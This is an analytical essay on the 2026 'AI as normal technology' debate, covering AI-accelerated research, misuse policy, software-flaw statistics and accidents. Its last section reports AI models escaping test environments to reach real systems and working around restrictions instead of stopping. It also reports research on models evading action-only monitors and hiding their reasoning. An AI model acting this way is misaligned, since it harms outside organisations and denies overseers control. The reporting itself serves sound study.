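Some of the evidence that Cotra and Narayanan wanted is now public. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Even if it is accurate, that share of the work alone implies only a modest speedup. If the work Claude led had once taken 26% of the staff's time and now took none, research would be about 1.35 times as fast. A larger speedup would have to come from AI helping people with the rest of their work.

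METR estimated a larger gain, a doubling of Anthropic's earlier pace. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that a small METR team spent eleven weeks examining performance data, computing power, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about fifteen employees. The team was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speedup, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI's help. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

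The doubling is uncertain. METR's estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when it included other companies' models. Much of the evidence concerned tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic redacted a good deal of what METR considered most informative.

Anthropic meets its threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" when overall capabilities improve, or are about to improve, at twice the fastest rate the company had sustained before AI contributed much, plausibly because AI is automating the research. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic already has. That is plausible, but the threshold refers to overall capabilities and METR mostly measured well-defined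 tasks.

Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also sees the report as a sign that full self-improvement may be less than a year away. But one doubling doesn't show that another will follow. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) explains why the pace of research alone can't show whether the feedback is self-amplifying. Research can speed up for other reasons while the feedback stays weak, and feedback can become self-amplifying before anyone notices an acceleration.

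Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate the strength of the feedback directly. They measured capability on an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score. For acceleration to sustain itself, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has raised productivity by 9% since coding agents arrived, though that figure has been rising. As of September 2026, the feedback was therefore probably too weak to sustain itself.

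Another, simpler explanation for Anthropic's faster pace is that it may have benefited from reasoning training later than OpenAI did. Reasoning models, also called "thinking" models, get much of their ability from a second stage of training called reinforcement learning. Since they appeared in September 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for other models. In a late 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. This fits a single speed-up at each company after it adopted the new training.

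METR partly agrees, since it thinks factors other than AI's help probably mattered more in late 2025. If a new training technique caused the increase, Anthropic should continue at its new, steady rate in 2027, but if feedback caused it, the rate should keep rising.

### The fall in pretraining loss

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) offers a different kind of evidence, the pretraining loss of the company's models. Measured before any reinforcement learning, this loss shows how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses 13 of these models, all tested on OpenAI's own code. Their loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is seven times as fast.

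Reasoning training can't explain this fall because it comes after the stage that the loss measures. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a commenter suggests instead that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once, with plenty of spare computing power. Two years of progress at the old rate would lower the loss by only 0.044, a drop the new trend produces in less than four months. But the old rate was slow partly because of the failure, so the backlog would probably have lowered the loss by more.

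Pachocki thinks AI could help produce a burst of advances in training methods as early as 2027. He places that burst in the future, so AI's own research was presumably not the main cause of the fall in 2026.

Loss also does not measure a large part of AI progress. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which have roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference in scores came from reinforcement learning. A sevenfold change in how fast loss falls therefore does not mean a sevenfold change in how fast AI becomes more useful.

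### Research that a computer can't score

Narayanan and Kapoor have tested AI on research that has no clear measure of success. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked the researchers who wrote two unpublished AI papers for the papers' main research questions. They gave these questions to AI agents, along with thousands of dollars' worth of computing and six days to write their own papers. The original researchers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

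The agents proposed some directions that the reviewers found impressive, but abandoned them after testing them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day. When an automated reviewer criticised the work, they added caveats instead of changing their approach. They left more than half of their budget unspent and exceeded strict length limits.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge these limits, and some of the group are publicly committed to one side of the debate. Several of the failures look like poor discipline, which better training or better software around the model might fix within a year or two.

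It is also unclear how much open-ended research an AI company needs. A company that wants lower loss or cheaper training can let agents try thousands of changes and keep whatever works. Kirgis and colleagues think this will speed up narrow improvements without leading to explosive progress. Cunningham and colleagues explain how these improvements might stall. If software already uses half of a chip's capacity, research can at most double the software's efficiency. But better algorithms have brought much larger gains, cutting the training needed to match the loss of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

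### Faster methods and faster effects

Most of this evidence concerns methods, and the normal technology view is that methods may improve quickly but society will not change as quickly. Cunningham and colleagues describe how both could be true. AI might become very good at the narrow skills needed to improve algorithms, and at much of mathematics and programming, while improving slowly at work that is harder to check. Research would then accelerate more than the economy.

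Amdahl's law also applies outside the laboratory. Suppose a new drug takes five years to design and ten to test on patients. If AI designed it in an afternoon, the wait would fall from fifteen years to ten. But the length of a trial doesn't limit how many drugs can be tested at the same time. If AI produced ten times as many promising drugs, and there were enough patients and money to test them together, medicine might change little for ten years and then change a great deal.

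Reliability is a harder case for Narayanan because he lists it among the barriers that companies won't solve in the lab. His team found that the accuracy of leading models rose sharply over about two years, while their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. This supports his view so far. But unlike a liability law or a clinical trial, reliability is partly a property of the model, and AI-led research might improve it. If that research improved reliability quickly across many kinds of work, progress in the lab would have removed one of the main outside barriers.

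Cotra also argued in the 2025 debate that the first dangerous effects may come from people willing to break the law, and that regulation and professional caution do much less to slow them down.

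## Accidents, misuse and the choice between resilience and restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor's economic forecast depends on slow adoption, but slow adoption does not protect against misuse, meaning harm done by a person who uses AI with ill intent. In their May 2026 essay on extraordinary intervention for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they concede that a criminal does not have to retrain staff, pass an audit or wait for a regulator before using AI. Their separate argument about misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, which they call the offence-defence balance, and on how well society has prepared.

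### Where to stop a phishing attack

AI companies train their models to refuse harmful requests. In the original Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this defence will always be brittle, because whether a request is harmful often depends on facts the model does not have.

"AI as Normal Technology" gives the example of phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into giving away a password or opening a dangerous link. The attacker might use AI to find employees of a large company on social media, pick out those who have posted personal details, and write each of them a persuasive email. A marketing department does much the same. Only the attacker's own program contains the whole plan, so the model that writes the email lacks the information to distinguish phishing from marketing.

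A developer could give the model more context, such as the user's messages and search history, so it could judge the user's intentions. Narayanan and Kapoor think this would make people less safe. It breaks the principle of least privilege, and anyone who extracted data from the system would get that personal information.

*AI as Normal Technology* proposes putting the main defences downstream of the model, where the attack reaches its target. Email filters catch suspicious messages, browsers warn about malicious websites, operating systems block unauthorised access, and companies train their staff. These defences work the same way whether a person or a machine wrote the email.

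Defenses would still have to improve. Suppose an attacker sends 10,000 emails. A filter stops 95% of them, 5% of the people who receive the rest give away a password, and a second login check blocks 90% of the attempts to use those passwords. The attacker gets into two or three accounts. If AI lets the same attacker send 100,000 emails, the number rises to 25. The filter would have to stop 99.5% of the emails to bring it back down.

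Narayanan and Kapoor want developers to keep training models to refuse, since this makes casual misuse harder. Their example of persuasive emails favours their argument because such emails have so many innocent uses. Far fewer people have a good reason to ask for detailed help with a dangerous pathogen, so refusing them does less harm to society.

Besides defences in the model and at the target, the company that runs the model can also defend against misuse, because it can see everything an account does over weeks. Anthropic's *Security* page describes a September 2026 report on operations that the company's investigators had detected and disrupted over eight months. Monitoring accounts provides some of the context that a single request lacks, but it doesn't work for open-weight models, which attackers can run on their own computers.

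### What resilience means

Downstream defences are part of a broader strategy that Narayanan and Kapoor take from Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens, who described four approaches to governing new technologies. Suppose a hospital wants an AI agent to order its medicines:

- *Risk analysis* means that a regulator estimates how likely and how serious the agent's mistakes would be, and sets conditions before the hospital can use it.
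- *Precaution* means that the regulator forbids the agent until its maker has shown that it is safe.
- *Liability* means that the hospital can use the agent, but somebody has to pay if a mistake harms a patient.
- *Resilience* means that the hospital keeps a reserve of essential medicines, and staff who can order by hand, so that treatment continues when the agent fails.

Marchant and Stevens think that risk analysis and precaution suit AI badly because its risks are hard to identify before people use it, and Narayanan and Kapoor agree. Marchant and Stevens prefer liability to either, but causes can be hard to prove, and the fear of lawsuits can discourage useful products. They define resilience as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". It requires action before something goes wrong, but mostly helps afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor also want society to be resilient to shocks that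 may or may not lead to harm, such as the theft of a powerful model.

The essay sorts resilience measures into four groups:

| Group | Examples | When it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening society in general | A free press, equitable labour markets | In any future |
| Laying the groundwork for defence and policy | Research on risks, disclosure by developers, technical experts in government, public understanding of AI | In any future |
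| Defending against particular harms | Early warning systems, incident reports, legal protection for researchers, incentives for software makers to use AI in defence | In any future |
| Spreading AI and authority over it | Competition, open-weight models, wide access to AI for defence, several regulators | If AI is normal technology. It might make a superintelligence harder to control |

Narayanan and Kapoor hope that people with very different views of AI can agree on the first three groups. They recommend the fourth cautiously and tell governments to be ready to change course. Changing course is hard with open-weight models. A government can close an agency or withdraw a subsidy, and a developer that holds back a model can still publish it later, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

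Resilience works best for harms that a society can absorb and recover from. In the hospital example, a reserve of medicines gets patients through a week without the ordering system, but it does nothing for a patient who has already died from the wrong drug. Nobody would be left to recover from extinction, so people who fear it have a consistent reason to want more than resilience.

### The case against nonproliferation

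The main alternative is nonproliferation, which limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI. Governments can restrict chip exports, require a licence to build or distribute powerful models, or ban open-weight ones. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this would be appealing, and possibly necessary, if AI were about to become a superintelligence. They reject it for two main reasons.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that governments could not enforce restrictions on who builds capable models. Many organisations have published the code, data and methods needed to build them. Training costs are small for a rich state, and better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering them for everyone else. Criminals can ignore a licensing law. Inspectors could watch the largest data centres, but this becomes less useful as smaller ones become capable of training such models.

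"AI as Normal Technology" also argues that nonproliferation creates single points of failure. If thousands of products depend on one model, an attacker who finds a weakness in it can exploit them all, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. If safety depends on keeping a model secret, one theft can defeat the whole policy. And if only a few companies have advanced models, only their staff can study those models closely enough to make them safer.

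Narayanan and Kapoor extend this criticism to a "mindset" of moving control as far up as possible, from users towards developers and governments. Developers who think this way might trust a model to make safety decisions on its own and give it more data to help it decide well. The model would then have more autonomy and access, the kind of power that people who fear superintelligence want to keep from AI.

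The enforcement argument shows that restriction can't work forever, but a delay can still be valuable if defenders use the time to prepare. The argument about single points of failure counts against relying on restriction alone, but a country could restrict the most dangerous models while strengthening its hospitals and power grid. Restriction and resilience conflict mainly when a restriction takes AI away from defenders, or when officials treat restriction as a substitute for preparation.

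### Thompson's objection

By the spring of 2026 Anthropic had restricted its new model, Claude Mythos, without any law requiring it to. The company said the model was too dangerous for general release. In April the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) described a mood of "paranoid caution" at the leading laboratories and singled out the model's apparent skill at hacking.

A month later, Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, called "AI as Normal Technology" one of the best and wisest pieces of writing about AI. Thompson thought the economic evidence fitted it well. American growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even for radiologists. Many of the things that alarm people about AI also happened with earlier technologies, including financial bubbles, monopolies and a period of unsafe products before regulators caught up.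 Locks and lockpicks developed in competition, as did computer viruses and antivirus software, without destroying the world.

Then Thompson asked what would follow if the essay was wrong. AI that writes its own code might build better versions of itself and acquire dangerous abilities faster than laws and governments could respond. Cars changed the world, Thompson wrote, but they "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". Narayanan and Kapoor quote Thompson's conclusion that if AI is abnormal in this way, the danger "compels the government to create extraordinary regulations" that stop companies from selling products the government considers too dangerous. They add that Thompson gives particular weight to abilities that appear in a model without its developers expecting them.

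Thompson can accept the economic half of the essay and reject the other half without contradiction. A bank may take ten years to rebuild its business around AI, while a thief needs one afternoon to use AI against the bank. Thompson's proposal is much vaguer than the objection, because it does not specify which products a government should block or who would decide.

### Encryption, bombs and uranium

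Narayanan and Kapoor answer that extraordinary measures have extremely serious drawbacks. Banning the sale of a model because criminals might misuse it meets two of the three criteria for an extraordinary measure described earlier, because it acts before any harm occurs and restricts people who would not cause it. A ban by emergency order would also meet the third, because it would bypass the normal process of government.

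Nuclear nonproliferation needed a treaty, an international agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. It was at least partly enforceable because a nuclear weapon requires enriched uranium or something equally hard to obtain. Narayanan and Kapoor see no such physical bottleneck for AI. They expect that a government trying to restrict AI would start by controlling chips, then restrict open-weight models, then require approval for each release and perhaps limit the movements of researchers. They ask supporters of restriction where they would stop.

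The comparison with uranium is only partly right. Training the largest models requires advanced chips, which few companies can make, but a finished model is a file that people can easily copy. Controls on chips can therefore delay a rival's research but do little to stop a criminal from using a model that someone else has published.

Their main historical example is encryption, which makes messages unreadable to outsiders. The US government feared that it would help criminals, so it restricted exports of encryption software, proposed that officials should always have a way to read private communications, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and later administrations reversed these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Similarly, the first draft of a bill written after the 1995 Oklahoma City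 bombing would have made it a crime to post any bomb-making instructions online, but the version that passed applied only to people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime.

Encryption is a convenient precedent because it mostly protects people. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite fuzzers, which are closer to AI because they find weaknesses in other people's software. These programs feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs to see what breaks, and for years they have found flaws on a scale that no person could match. Anyone can download them, and they have become standard tools of defence. But a fuzzer usually shows only that something breaks, and a skilled person then has to work out whether an attacker could use the flaw, whereas AI agents can do more of that work too.

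The history also includes lasting restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that dynamite attacks led Americans to accept more FBI surveillance. They admit that the early internet was unsafe enough for fifteen-year-olds to bring down major shopping sites, and that government action might have reduced the harm. Their examples show that societies can adapt to dangerous tools without banning them, but may suffer considerable damage first.

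### If governments do not prepare

Narayanan and Kapoor themselves raise the weakest point in the reply, which is that governments have a poor record on resilience. Resilience depends on the same slow policymaking that makes emergency orders tempting. Restricting a few companies also feels fairer, because the burden falls on those who create the risk. They expect governments either to invest heavily in resilience or to be forced into more onerous and less effective measures.

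A government has to choose between the resilience it will pay for and the restrictions it can enforce. If schools and hospitals will remain badly protected for years, a temporary limit on the most dangerous models becomes more attractive. Narayanan and Kapoor, who favour resilience, can reply that a government too disorganised to help hospitals would also run a licensing system badly. But licensing a handful of developers takes far fewer officials than protecting thousands of hospitals.

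They also accept that restricting access "might be helpful in the short run". Anthropic's Project Glasswing is a test of such short-term restriction. From April 2026 it gave selected partners access to Mythos so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar model. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that the company later combined the project with another programme and created three levels of access for defenders. This head start helps only if defenders use it to repair flaws.

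### A hundred thousand software flaws

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would tend to favour defenders in cybersecurity, because software makers can find and fix flaws in their own systems. The figures for 2026 confirm part of this. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly recorded software flaws for the year by November 13, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025 by another count. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the increase to searches with AI.

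The count of recorded flaws can rise without software becoming less safe, because programmers often introduced the flaws long before anyone recorded them. Part of the rise is also administrative, since more organisations can now issue the official identification numbers, according to the public scoreboard Zero Day Clock. But disclosures of serious flaws have also risen. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) found that notable organisations disclosed about 1,300 high- or critical-severity flaws in June, about 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos.

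Attackers still exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws. In July, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported a similar share for flaws that AI had found. It also cited a VulnCheck researcher's view that AI was so far helping research more than attacks.

If the share of flaws that are exploited stayed at 1.4% while the total doubled, the number exploited would also double, from about 670 in 2025 to about 1,400 by mid-November 2026. Zero Day Clock advises against dividing the number of exploited flaws by the total, because a change in who may record flaws affects only the total. The share for 2026 may still rise, because attackers have had less time to use the newest flaws.

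Counting exploited flaws directly avoids some of these problems. Google's security analysts counted 141 between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, in *Google*). The monthly rate rose by about two thirds. Google counts far fewer exploited flaws than VulnCheck, so their totals are not comparable, but both suggest a substantial rise.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reports that AI is changing the pace of attacks as well as the discovery of software flaws. The analysts think attackers may be using AI mainly to study flaws that companies have already announced and repaired, which is easier than finding new ones. An AI research agent found one serious flaw in a company's remote-access software. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of the public announcement, and five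 more had joined within a week. The magazine Infosecurity reported in October that, according to the rating company Moody's, organisations typically take three months to repair flaws that attackers exploit.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

Project Glasswing shows the same gap from the defenders' side. By November 2 Anthropic had counted 37,966 possible flaws. Its public ledger listed 217 as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers but still open, or about 22 open reports for each recorded fix (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). The ledger had gained only 15 fixes in about two months, while the number of possible flaws rose by almost 12,000, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

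The actual repair record is better than this. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compared the review with Anthropic's own figures and found that maintainers had published repairs for 629 flaws, of which the ledger marked only 217 as fixed. About one in eight of the 5,087 reports sent had therefore led to a repair. The public figures also exclude repairs that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco have quietly made to their own products. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

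Even one in eight is a low rate after seven months, and people are the bottleneck. Anthropic had checked about 6,000 of the first 29,000 possible flaws by October and said it could not check them faster. By then it had also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for them. Many maintainers of open-source software are volunteers. The lead developer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 did not describe real security flaws and six described minor ones.

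These delays also make it harder to sustain the custom of keeping a flaw secret until its maintainer has had time to repair it. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the company's deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting in January 2027. The company reasons that a flaw one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another, so secrecy protects users for less time. But publishing an unrepaired flaw also helps attackers, and volunteer maintainers have no more time for repairs than before. Anthropic tries to make up for this by including a repair with its reports where possible.

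The prediction has come true for finding flaws but not yet for fixing them. Narayanan and Kapoor's own account of slow adoption explains why. A hospital has to test a repair, schedule it and keep its machines running, while an attacker doesn't have to do any of this. If they are right about how slowly organisations change, a hospital can rely less on AI to protect it. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, recommends that security teams choose what to repair based on which flaws attackers are using and which systems matter most, instead of severity scores. This would shorten the list of repairs for a hospital with few staff to make them.

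### Biological weapons

Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument about biology. AI may make some information easier to get, but an attacker also needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill. Governments can act at those later steps by making suppliers of synthetic DNA screen their orders, keeping track of dangerous materials and asking trusted experts to look for gaps. These measures help whether or not an attacker uses AI. The original essay says that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, because information about biological weapons is already online.

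Past failures give this some support. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological attacks in the early 1990s killed nobody. But a chatbot can answer questions about why an experiment failed, which a web page cannot. Experiments could test how much of the missing skill AI can supply, for instance by comparing beginners with and without AI on harmless laboratory work.

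The evidence is much thinner on biology than on software. Software defenders can study hundreds of exploited flaws a year, whereas biological attacks are so rare that a year without one reveals very little. The success of downstream defences against hackers also does not carry over easily to biology. A company can send a software fix to millions of computers in an afternoon, but although Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, American regulators authorised it eleven months later. An attacker can also get around screening by finding just one supplier that does not check.

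The case for restricting what models will help with is therefore stronger in biology than in cybersecurity. Few people need detailed help with dangerous pathogens, defenders gain less from wide access, and vulnerabilities take far longer to fix. Narayanan and Kapoor treat removing such knowledge from models as a form of nonproliferation, which they oppose "with limited exceptions". Biology is a good candidate for such an exception.

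### Accidents in complicated systems

An accident, in the essay's sense, happens when a system does not work as its makers designed it to. Unlike misuse, it needs no ill intent. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) argues that such accidents may become a lasting feature of economies that use AI. Jackson draws on Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents*, which argues that some accidents are inevitable in systems that have little slack for catching errors and whose parts interact in ways nobody can foresee.

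Suppose a hospital's AI agent misreads a unit and orders ten times as much of a drug as it needs. A supplier's agent takes the order as a sign of shortage and raises the price. Agents at other hospitals see the higher price and order early, and within minutes there is a real shortage. Only the first agent made an obvious mistake, so a safety check on each agent might not catch the problem. Some slack would help, such as a reserve of the drug or a day's delay on unusually large orders.

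Companies are not well prepared for this. Jackson cites a 2026 Deloitte survey of firms that already use AI, in which almost a quarter used AI agents at least moderately, but only one in five had a mature system for governing them.

Jackson adds a commercial argument for resilience, that the value of AI depends on what remains after the cost of accidents. For example, a firm that adopts AI now might gain $10 million a year from it and lose $4 million a year to accidents. A rival that waits two years and prepares better might make the same gain but lose only $1 million a year. After six years both would have netted $36 million, and the rival would be ahead from then on. The argument is weaker when accidents harm other people, because the careless firm then keeps its gains and somebody else pays for the damage.

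### When a test reaches the outside world

In 2026 some of the most closely watched accidents happened inside AI companies. In July Anthropic reported three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet from a test environment and accessed real systems. In September Google said its Gemini model had breached three companies during a security test, according to a headline in The Record. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described further actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most of those cases the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal.

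These cases count against Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 claim that benefits and risks arise "primarily from AI deployment rather than from development", which they use to argue that the speed of progress in methods matters little. No customer had deployed these agents for the work in question. The organisations whose systems were reached had not chosen to adopt the agents, so their own caution about adopting AI could not protect them.

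The best reply is that a company deploys an agent whenever it connects the agent to systems other people depend on, even if the company calls this a test. A model that produces text on an isolated computer harms nobody outside. The harm became possible once the agent could reach the internet, and limits on access are the kind of external control Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. The word "primarily" also allows for exceptions, and products with hundreds of millions of users probably still cause far more harm than tests do.

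This reply preserves the claim but changes its implications. If deployment can begin in the laboratory, a rule that applies only when a company sells a product takes effect too late. The speed of progress in methods also matters more, because each new model first runs inside the company that built it, often before anyone knows what it can do.

Supervising these tests is also getting harder. Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they act, and developers read it for signs of trouble. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that they can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. When researchers told models to escape from weak simulated test environments, recent models got past a monitor that could see only their actions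 more often than earlier ones did. The institute says no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning.

The models in those experiments were following instructions, so the results show what they can do but not what they would do without those instructions. Still, the results make it harder to treat deception as an ordinary engineering problem, and they strengthen the case for fixed limits, such as keeping a model off the internet.

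In October, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This protects outsiders during the tests but makes the tests less realistic. An agent tested only in isolation will first use the live internet when a customer runs it, and some faults that a riskier test would have revealed will appear then.
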